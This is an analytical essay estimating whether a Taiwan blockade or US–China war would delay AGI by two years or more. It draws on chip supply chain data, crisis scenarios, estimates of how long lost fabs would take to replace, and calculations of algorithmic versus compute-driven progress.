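# Would a Taiwan crisis or US–China war substantially delay AGI?

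## What would a Taiwan crisis take away from AI developers?

Taiwan is a self-governing island of 23 million people that China claims as its own territory. The United States might defend it by force but deliberately leaves its intentions vague. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories on the island, nearly all of which belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A blockade, an invasion or a war between the United States and China could cut AI developers off from new hardware.

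AI models need large amounts of computing power ("compute") to train and run, so a cut in chip supply might delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Forecasters use stricter and looser versions of that definition, so dates from different forecasts are not always comparable. A delay counts as substantial if AGI arrives at least two years later than it would have without the crisis. The two-year threshold is a convention, but some threshold is necessary because almost any interruption in chip supply would delay AI developers by a few weeks. The question assumes that a crisis happens, so the likelihood of one matters only for forecasting when AGI will actually arrive.

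### From the design to the data center

Designing an AI chip and making one are separate businesses. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips in the United States and pays other companies to make them. Nearly all of the physical work happens abroad, according to *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) by the research organization Epoch AI.

Nvidia sends a finished design to TSMC. In a TSMC factory, or fab, machines print the circuits layer by layer onto discs of silicon called wafers, which are then cut into bare processor dies. A die processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and comes mostly from South Korea. Advanced packaging then puts processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS and does most of this work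 in Taiwan too. Nvidia sells the packaged chips to foreign server makers, who sell complete servers to American data center owners such as Microsoft. Some parts cross the US border three times, because companies import them from Asia, send them to Mexico for assembly into servers, and import them again at a much higher price.

A fab on American soil does not get around all this. TSMC now has fabs in Arizona, but wafers from US fabs often go back to Taiwan for packaging, according to a press summary in Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, puts the US share of world capacity for assembling, testing and packaging chips at under 3% by revenue in ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), with China and Taiwan dominant. (That figure covers packaging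 of every kind, including the cheap kind, so it is a rough guide at best to the advanced step.)

Buying from someone other than Nvidia wouldn't help much either. Sherry Hsiao describes how the alternatives also depend on Taiwan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026). AMD's competing Helios system relies on at least five Taiwanese companies for packaging and server assembly, and OpenAI went to TSMC for Jalapeño, its first AI chip. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, has 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan, so a buyer with a second source of processors would still need to find many other parts.

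### Why estimates of Taiwan's share differ

Published figures for Taiwan's share of "advanced" chips range from about half to more than 90%, mostly because people count different things.

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2025) found that factories in Taiwan had 52% of capacity at 5 nanometers and below in the third quarter of 2023, compared with 18% in South Korea, 15% in the United States and none in China. Bloomberg Economics counts only logic chips, which process data rather than store it, and puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced capacity at 62%, using 2024 data. Taiwan's share also depends on the cutoff. The Japanese bank MUFG, in *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), puts it at over 60% of production below 10 nanometers and over 90% below 3.

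Taiwan's share is highest under the narrowest definitions. ITIF, citing a 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, reports that Taiwan had 92% of capacity for "the most complex logic chips" in 2022. The same source puts Taiwan's share of all semiconductors at 18% and US capacity in the top category at zero. The Federal Reserve's US figure for a year later is 15%, which is hard to reconcile with zero unless the two categories differ considerably.

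Another mistake is to treat TSMC's share of chip manufacturing as Taiwan's. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts TSMC's share of advanced chip manufacturing at 90% in 2024, but that figure includes the company's fabs outside Taiwan. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) count the supply chain positions held by each country's companies separately from those located on its territory, and the two counts can differ widely. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one.

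For AI, the top of the range is the better guide, because the advanced fabs outside Taiwan mostly don't make leading AI chips, and a design made for one company's production process can't simply be moved to another's. If the 62% figure is right, more than a third of advanced logic capacity would survive the loss of Taiwan, and some of that might be usable fairly soon for phones or laptops.

### What would stop and what would survive

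A Taiwan crisis would stop new chips from arriving, but in most scenarios it would not affect the chips already in data centers. AI developers could keep training and running models on those chips for as long as the hardware lasted. The distinction between the compute stock (everything installed) and the yearly flow of additions therefore matters more than any of the market shares above.

The global stock of AI chips passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement.) Running the whole stock takes over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses.

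But the supply of new chips is large relative to the stock already installed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to data on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone, which supplies Google's in-house chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, around an eighth of what the world had installed at the start of the year.

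If the amount of AI compute added each year grows steadily by a factor of 2.5, the total grows at the same pace, and about 60% of all AI compute (1 − 1/2.5) is less than a year old at any time. If a crisis then completely stopped the supply of new chips, developers would keep the chips they already had, apart from breakdowns. But after one year they would have 40% of the compute they would have had on trend, and after two years 16% (1/2.5²). The trend might have slowed anyway, in which case the gap would be smaller.

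Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States or belongs to American companies. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 71% and 72% are similar only by coincidence, because these companies also run data centers abroad and others own plenty of the compute in the United States.

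Most developers of frontier models rent the chips they train on rather than owning them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page. With no new supply, these developers would depend on their contracts with a handful of cloud companies, some of which build competing models. A shortage could therefore hurt particular developers much more than you would expect from the world totals.

### Four kinds of crisis

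How much of the flow stops, and for how long, depends on what China does and how others respond. Bloomberg Economics published a set of scenarios in February 2026 that ranges from war to reconciliation, and it helps to fill in four cases with different consequences for chips. (The scenario its analysts think most likely, a further rise in tension without a major crisis, costs the world economy 0.2% of GDP and would barely register in chip supply.)

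In a short blockade, China closes the sea and air routes for weeks or months. It might present this as customs inspections of everything bound for the island. Chip inventories around the world would run out within weeks. The fabs would be unharmed, but they need imported materials and energy, and if they stood idle during the blockade, exports could take months to restart. AI developers would lose as much time as the blockade and the restart took.

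A long blockade here means one that lasts a year or more and leaves the fabs intact. Bloomberg Economics models a one-year blockade, mainly to make it comparable with its other scenarios, but expects a real one to end much sooner because outside powers would break it or China would lift it. A blockade could also turn into a war, so this case is not fully separate from the next two.

A war could also destroy the fabs or put them in Chinese hands. Military targets in Taiwan lie close to industrial sites, so an invasion could damage the fabs even if Chinese forces tried to spare them. Cyberattacks might cut their utilities, and engineers might not want to work under siege. China's opponents could also disable the fabs themselves. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) recounts that a US Army journal has advocated bombing TSMC's plants if China invades. It adds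 that ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, now reportedly builds in a switch to disable them remotely. American AI developers would lose about as much from capture as from destruction. Chinese developers would gain from capture only if the machines still ran and foreign materials and spare parts kept arriving, neither of which looks likely.

The broadest scenario is a US–China war that also hits South Korea, Japan or data centers. South Korea supplies most HBM and has the most cutting-edge chipmaking capacity outside Taiwan, so closing its ports would cut off both a necessary component and an obvious substitute for Taiwan's production. Missile attacks, sabotage or hacking against data centers would shrink the existing stock of compute, which a blockade cannot do. Bloomberg Economics includes disrupted ports in Japan, South Korea and Southeast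 Asia in its war scenario but assumes that neither power strikes the other's homeland, so its estimates exclude strikes on data centers in either country.

Its estimates for the first year are as follows.

| | Year-long blockade | US–China war |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% (about $10.6 trillion) |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% (assumed, from other modern wars) |
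| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of other chip-using industries | −30% | −65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | stops |

These numbers combine three shocks: lost chips, lost trade and a fall in financial markets. The chip estimate crudely assumes that a factory which loses 60% of its chips loses 60% of its output. The loss would be smaller if factories had stockpiles, and larger if the missing chips were what supply chain specialists call "golden screws", small parts without which the whole product cannot ship. In the extreme case, where every industry that depends on chips stopped, the war would cost more than 15% of world GDP. The $10.6 trillion estimate also assumes a year of war, although Bloomberg Economics considers a few months of fighting plausible.

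These figures do not measure AI progress, and a world 9.6% poorer could still train models on the chips it had. But the financial shock would also affect AI developers. US investment in computing equipment is roughly $400 billion a year, as Epoch AI notes, and much of it depends on optimism about AI. Bloomberg Economics warns that with Taiwan's fabs offline, a market crash and a slump in investment could push losses beyond its estimates. Developers could not buy new chips in any case, but a crash might also leave some of them unable to pay for the chips they rent.

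### Who would lose more?

In the blockade scenario, China loses nearly three times as large a share of its GDP as the United States does. Daniel Carey of Epoch AI similarly estimates in *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US* (October 2026) that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Both estimates use input-output tables, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they had used different methods.

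An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other. It can be used to find the chips a country consumes inside other products. A carmaker, for example, buys some chips directly and gets more inside the braking systems and displays that its suppliers deliver. In the textbook version, a matrix A holds the amount of each input that an industry needs per dollar of output. If f is what final customers buy, total output x must satisfy x = Ax + f, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹f. The inverse is the sum I + A + A² + …, where A captures the direct suppliers, A² the suppliers' suppliers, and so on. Its semiconductor row shows how much chip content lies behind each final product. The calculation needs data that separate chips from the rest of the electronics industry. The OECD only recently compiled such data across countries, for its working paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor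 supply chain*. Carey traces chips through such tables to model both a Taiwan shock and a decoupling of the US and Chinese economies.

The 2.7 figure is for whole economies. China builds a large share of the world's phones, computers and appliances, all of which contain chips, and that alone would raise its exposure. The figure doesn't necessarily apply to AI, where the United States may well suffer more than China because it has been receiving seven times as much AI compute and so has far more new supply to lose. According to Hsiao, Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at TSMC or any other foreign fab.

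China's own chip production would replace little of the lost supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025, and that supply would stop when everyone else's did.

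## How quickly could the lost chips be made elsewhere?

Published estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chips range from 20 months to 20 years, partly because people mean different things by "replace". A rival could match TSMC's technology long before it matched TSMC's volume. AI developers could also recover their chip supply well before the United States could do without Taiwan altogether.

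### Where the estimates come from

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a report's claim that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a forecast that world output of microprocessors would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The post doesn't state what the 20-month estimate assumes about engineers, equipment or trade. "Catch up" most naturally means making chips as advanced as TSMC's, not as many of them. If so, the estimate measures a technology gap between companies and is weak evidence of how fast anyone could rebuild the lost capacity.

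The 15-year forecast comes from a 2022 newsletter that accompanied an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. Guests on the same episode spoke of falling a decade or more behind, so the two figures shouldn't count as separate estimates. The newsletter assumes that a war or embargo destroys Taiwan's entire chip industry, including its suppliers of materials, and that engineering know-how takes decades to recover.

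The forecast looks too pessimistic. Taiwan has only about 18% of the world's capacity for chips of all kinds, so output could fall to early-2000s levels only if fabs in other countries stopped as well. The podcast's host has argued that Samsung and Intel depend on Taiwanese inputs, which would take years to replace, but this dependence is weak evidence that output would nearly collapse for 15 years.

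A 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chipmakers' trade body, falls between these extremes. It estimated that if Taiwan's foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, were permanently lost, replacing them would take at least three years and $350 billion (quoted in McCallion 2022, *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan*). The estimate covers all of Taiwan's foundry output, most of which is unrelated to AI.

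Eric Breckenfeld, one of the ChinaTalk guests, directed technology policy at the SIA, so the gap between three years and a decade is not a dispute between rival camps. He also began with a few years of construction, but then added the time new fabs would need to reach good yields (a high share of working chips on each wafer) without TSMC's engineers. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much the loss of those engineers would delay production.

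TSMC's key engineers would be the obvious people to start up new fabs abroad, but Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, consider it unlikely that Taiwan would evacuate them. They studied evacuation as a way to keep the fabs from being useful to China. TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees are too many to move, but a much smaller group has skills that are hard to write down or teach. Japan and South Korea would be the most practical destinations. Taiwan would have to hold out long enough to get these engineers away, correctly identify who was irreplaceable, and accept lower chip output in the middle of a war.

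Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* gives an even longer estimate, putting American independence from both Taiwan and China at least 20 years away. Such independence is a much harder goal than restoring the supply of AI chips. The article also reports an expert's warning that one well-placed missile could stop new iPhones for three years, which is close to the SIA figure.

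If the fabs survive, the relevant delay is the time needed to repair them rather than build new ones. McCallion quotes a US congressional commission's finding that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment in the fabs, and that repairing or replacing it would take months or years, depending on the machine. A new advanced fab costs more than $20 billion and takes three to five years to bring into operation, according to bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. A company that started one during a long blockade would be betting that Taiwan would still be closed, or too risky to rely on, when the fab opened.

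### Fabs outside Taiwan

TSMC's own foreign fabs are the quickest substitute, because they use TSMC's processes and customers could keep many of their designs. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), one of six planned fabs in Arizona was running by May 2026, reportedly with high yields. Semafor reports that TSMC plans to open the next Arizona fab sooner than expected and will make more advanced chips in Japan than it originally intended.

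TSMC's output in Arizona is still small. The company planned its first plant there for 5-nanometer chips, and Aranca's *Impact of China–Taiwan Geopolitical Risks on Semiconductor Sector* (2022) estimated that plant at about 2% of TSMC's total output. Six plants of the same size would make roughly 12%. The later ones may be larger, but TSMC has been growing in Taiwan too. Because Arizona wafers often still go back to Taiwan for packaging, some of that output couldn't be used until packaging lines opened elsewhere.

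The US government hopes for much more. Trump has said he expects the United States to have 50% of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. The Stimson Center describes a different goal of meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic production by the same date. In February 2026, Taiwan's government said it would be impossible to move 40% of its capacity to the United States.

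An industry projection also falls well short of Trump's figure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*, the SIA expects the United States to make 28% of chips below 10 nanometers in 2032 and Taiwan 47%. That projection predates the January 2026 trade agreement, in which Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in US chip and AI industries. Even so, to match Trump's figure, the US share would have to be nearly double the projected 28%, and reach that level three years earlier.

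Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that reshoring will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage. Hsiao points to shortages of labor and water as well as the speed of AI development. The doubt seems justified for a crisis in the next two or three years. For one in the early 2030s it is weaker, since several more Arizona fabs should be running by then. Even then they might struggle without support from Taiwan. TSMC has said that it does not intend to move its research and development off the island, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent War?*

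Samsung and Intel are the other candidates. Samsung has made advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and Apple in the past, and it also makes memory. Intel mostly makes its own products but is trying to win more outside customers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Neither could quickly take over TSMC's orders. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that the move would take years because other fabs would have no free capacity and a design needs a lot of rework before a different fab can make it with decent yields.

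In 2022 Aranca estimated that Samsung was about a third of TSMC's size, with average yields below 60%, compared with more than 80% at TSMC. This difference matters more for AI chips because they are so large. In the simplest model, defects land on a wafer at random with density D, and a die of area A works with probability e^(−AD). If one die is eight times as large as another, its yield is the smaller die's yield to the eighth power. A process that gives 80% working phone chips (about 1 square centimeter each) would give 17% working AI dies of 8 square centimeters, and one that gives 60% would give less than 2%. Real yields are much better than this because designers build in spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Samsung's process may also have improved since 2022. Even so, a fab that is good enough for phones may be nearly useless for the largest AI chips.

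Since the SIA study came out, a fab in Arizona has started production, which makes Taiwan easier to replace. But TSMC has also come to depend more on the chips that are hardest to make elsewhere, which makes replacing it harder. Chips below 10 nanometers brought in half of its revenue according to Aranca's 2022 report, while chips at 7 nanometers and below brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* argued in 2023 that replacing Taiwan's chips would be nearly impossible even over several years.

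### Could AI developers outbid everyone else?

AI developers would not need to replace all of Taiwan's output, because they could try to outbid phone and PC makers for the capacity that survived. They could afford to pay a great deal for it. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) gives the example of an Nvidia chip that sells for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75%, so Nvidia pays its suppliers about $10,000. Nvidia could pay them three times as much and still keep $10,000 per chip without raising its price, and in a shortage the price would certainly rise.

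Fabs outside Taiwan could in principle make as many AI processor dies as the whole world did before, once companies had adapted their designs and raised yields. Epoch AI has found that AI chips use only a modest share of the world's advanced logic dies, and more than a third of advanced logic capacity may be outside Taiwan. Governments might object to AI companies buying so much of the remaining supply, since weapons, cars and hospital equipment need chips too.

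Packaging and memory are harder to reallocate. AI chips already use about 90% of both CoWoS packaging and HBM, according to Epoch AI, leaving almost nothing to take from phones or PCs. In a crisis confined to Taiwan, memory would be the smaller problem, because SK hynix and Samsung make most HBM in South Korea and the American company Micron makes some. Most CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan and would be lost, so packaging would probably delay AI chips longer than die production would.

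Estimates that count only fabs leave out this constraint. But packaging lines don't need the finest lithography, so companies could probably build them faster than fabs. Developers might also settle for simpler chips with ordinary memory and packaging, which would be much slower but better than none.

### What the Iran war shows about outbidding

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 provided a partial test. It mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium. Taiwan and South Korea each generate 30–40% of their electricity from gas, and fabs use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas. In an April analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You concluded that even a prolonged closure probably wouldn't interrupt AI chip production.

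Chipmakers spend little on energy relative to their revenue. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At average industrial prices, that cost roughly $3 billion, or under 3% of the company's revenue. You estimates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the fabs, whereas gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70%. Experts interviewed by The New York Times expected chipmakers to outbid other users for helium, although the logistics might be difficult.

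The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), similarly found in May that the supply shock had mostly affected prices, but warned that Asian supply chains could still face physical shortages like those during the pandemic.

The analysis supports the idea that surviving chipmakers could secure scarce inputs and that production of the most profitable chips would be the last to stop, but it is a weak guide to a war over Taiwan. In the Iran war, the fabs were working and needed inputs that were expensive but still available somewhere. If missiles destroyed the fabs, paying more would not restore the lost capacity until someone had built and staffed new plants. Higher bids would only determine who got the remaining chips. Even a blockade that spared the fabs would be different, because ships that can't reach Taiwan can't deliver gas or helium at any price. According to the analysis,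 a dramatic escalation or a spread to other regions could also change its conclusions.

### Inputs that a US–China war would cut off

New and surviving fabs would need materials, machines and spare parts, some of which come from China. Chinese companies supply nearly all the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals used in semiconductors. China has restricted exports of both, as well as heavy rare earths. The Stimson Center notes that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, and that Japan's effort to build a rare-earth supply chain without China has taken 15 years.

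If chipmakers had to wait 15 years for substitutes, a full cutoff could push replacement times toward the top of the range. But *AI Supply Chains*, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, found that the restrictions had not yet directly reduced chip output, so chipmakers evidently had stocks or other suppliers. This is only modest reassurance, because a wartime cutoff would be tighter and would apply to every country on the American side. Helium could also be short if the Gulf was still disrupted, although the United States produces about a third of the world's supply.

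Machines may be a tighter limit than minerals, because every advanced fab depends on ASML. Yadav and Reason say TSMC has half of ASML's machines worldwide. If a war destroyed the ones in Taiwan, ASML would have to replace much of its installed base while also equipping new fabs, with every chipmaker ordering at once. In a long blockade the machines would survive, but nobody could move them out of Taiwan.

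The war could also spread to countries that would make the replacement chips. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* reports one analyst's scenario, in which a conflict devastates South Korea as well as Taiwan and sets electronics back by 15 to 20 years. Intel would survive, and Micron could in principle still make some HBM, but AI developers would lose Samsung's fabs and most of the world's HBM at the same time as TSMC. An estimate that recovery would take a decade or more is easier to defend for this kind of war than for the loss of Taiwan alone.

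### What China could make alone

China's fabs might keep running through a war. The LessWrong post argues that stopping them would be difficult without bombing the mainland. But they would lose access to foreign equipment, and they already lag well behind Taiwan's. Wu Cheng-wen, who heads Taiwan's National Science Council, puts the gap at more than ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC*. Others put it at only three. Wu has a political interest in the answer, and the two sides may also be measuring different things, since a factory can produce a few good chips years before it can produce them cheaply and in bulk.

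For AI, volume matters more, and Huawei's output of AI compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's. US export controls limit the main ways Huawei could scale up, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

But the 4% figure compares Huawei's output with what Nvidia produces using TSMC. If a crisis cut Nvidia's output to 4% of its previous level, the two companies would produce similar amounts of new compute. China could then match the yearly flow of new American chips without making any progress, although the United States would keep its far larger existing stock. A war would probably cut Huawei's foreign memory supply too, and then Nvidia's output would have to fall further to match Huawei's.

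Developers could also train frontier models on chips made with older processes, such as those of the Chinese foundry SMIC. Yadav and Reason suggest this would cost less than 10 to 20 times as much as training on the newest chips. A government might pay that for one important model, but paying it for an entire industry's computing would be much harder, in China or anywhere else.

### Low, middle and high replacement times

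The table gives the time until AI developers could again buy as much new compute per year as they did just before the crisis. Returning to the previous trend would be harder. If purchases had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be nearly 16 times higher after three years (2.5³), although better chip designs would make up some of the difference. The 20-month figure has no stated assumptions, so the low case lists what would have to go right for a recovery to take about that long. The middle case seems most likely if Taiwan's fabs are lost and South Korea stays out of the war.

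| | Time | Engineers | Fabs and equipment | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About 2 years | Many of TSMC's key staff work abroad | AI developers outbid others for Samsung, Intel and Arizona capacity; new packaging lines open quickly | Open everywhere except Taiwan |
| Middle | 3–5 years | Some escape; rivals learn the rest slowly | Companies build new fabs and packaging lines; ASML delivers on time | China stops mineral exports, but stocks and other suppliers suffice |
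| High | 10–15 years | Most are dead, trapped or unwilling to work | South Korean plants are lost too; machines and parts are scarce | A long US–China war cuts off minerals and Asian shipping |

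## How much later would AGI arrive with few or no new chips?

If AI developers went three years without new chips, AGI would probably arrive less than three years late. Existing chips would keep running, and researchers would keep finding methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. This algorithmic progress raises effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. The length of the delay depends on how much of AI's recent improvement came from extra chips, and on whether algorithms would keep improving as fast without them.

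### From lost chips to lost time

The world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. These rates allow a rough, illustrative conversion from lost chips to lost time, assuming that AGI arrives at a fixed but unknown level of effective compute.

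Because the two growth factors multiply, their logarithms add. Compute contributes ln 2.6 ≈ 0.96 a year and algorithms ln 6 ≈ 1.79, for a total of 2.75, so compute supplies about 35% of the growth in effective compute. If new chips stop for three years and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, developers lose 35% of three years' progress, or about one year. If the shortage also halves algorithmic progress, growth drops to about a third of its usual rate and they lose about two years.

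Each year without new chips would thus delay AGI by about four months in the first case and eight in the second. A substantial delay, meaning at least two years, would take a freeze of nearly six years in the first case but only three in the second. Replacing Taiwan's chips would most likely take three to five years, so whether the delay would be substantial could depend on how algorithms behave.

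The delay also depends on how close AGI was when the crisis began. Suppose it was one year away, so that effective compute had 2.75 log units left to grow. Algorithmic progress alone would supply that growth in about 18 months, so AGI would arrive six months late, halfway through the freeze. If algorithms improved at half that speed, the same growth would take just over three years, and AGI would arrive two years late.

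| Time to AGI without a crisis | Delay from a three-year freeze, algorithms at full pace | Delay from a three-year freeze, algorithms at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 1 year |
| 1 year | 6 months | 2 years |
| 2 years or more | 1 year | 2 years |

Being close to AGI helps much less if algorithms slow down too.

A 90% cut in chip shipments would at first do nearly as much damage as a total one. About 60% of the stock is less than a year old, so shipments at a tenth of the past year's level would add only about 6% to it over the next year, compared with 160% on trend. (If the cut were 90% of the next year's planned shipments instead, the remainder would add 16%.) Small surviving sources of chips, such as the Arizona fabs, would therefore do little to shorten the delay until their output grew.

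### How much do algorithms contribute?

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, then fitted the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's capability, F its training compute and b the quality of its algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

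Because there are data on only three families, the plausible saving ranges from none to fiftyfold. In the worked example, a three-year freeze would delay AGI by seven months with a fiftyfold saving and by the full three years with none.

The paper's capability scale also gives a more direct estimate. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, it would have risen by about 0.3 units a year, so a three-year freeze would cause a delay of about 1.4 years. This delay is longer than in the worked example because training runs have grown faster than the total stock. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Using 5 instead of 2.6 in the worked example raises compute's share to 47% and gives the same 1.4 years.

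Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

That is little compute by current standards. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 1,000 H100s perform about 10²⁴ operations in a two-month run, so a run of 10²⁶ needs about 100,000 H100s, less than 1% of the world's stock in January 2026. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

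The same account compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The comparison shows that a new method can greatly improve a model, but not that it can do so without additional compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too.

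Developers have also become better at running finished models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of compute grew about 1.8-fold. If all of that gain came from software, a fixed stock of chips could still run about 1.8 times as many agents each year. Some of it may have come from newer chips with faster memory, and that part would stop if the chip supply froze.

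### Does algorithmic progress need more and more chips?

All of these estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. Researchers test new methods by training models, often many times, so a developer with more chips can test more ideas at a larger scale. Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better algorithms come from more experiments, part of the sixfold gain came from chips, and the first column of the table is too optimistic.

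*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) turns this view into a model. Algorithm quality A follows dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ, where E is the compute available for experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of AI capabilities, and if compute stops growing, progress eventually fades out.

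One forecast measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028, AI that completes one-month software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays come from slower compute growth alone, without a war or a halt in chip supply.

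The equation also shows how quickly a freeze would slow research. If λ = 1, twice the experiment compute brings twice the progress. With E constant and the growth rates from the worked example, the growth rate of algorithms then falls as 1/(1 + 0.96t), where t is the number of years since the freeze began. Developers would make about 70% of their usual algorithmic progress in the first year and 47% over the first three years. The three-year figure is close to the half-pace case, so assuming a halving is reasonable if this model is right. But in this model the delay would keep growing after chips returned, from about two years toward the full three, because research would have fallen behind along with the hardware.

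The model's main weakness is that it leaves out research labor. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, they add labor as a second input, and progress then slows less as long as labor keeps growing.

AI systems already supply some of that labor. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks between August and October. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that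 faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

This is the best recent evidence that research can speed up without a matching increase in chips, but it has large gaps. The acceleration could be from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on the benchmarks and method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, so the company was far from short of chips.

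Training also accounts for only part of a developer's compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more compute to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. When the effect of the extra compute is counted separately, AI assistance explains less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

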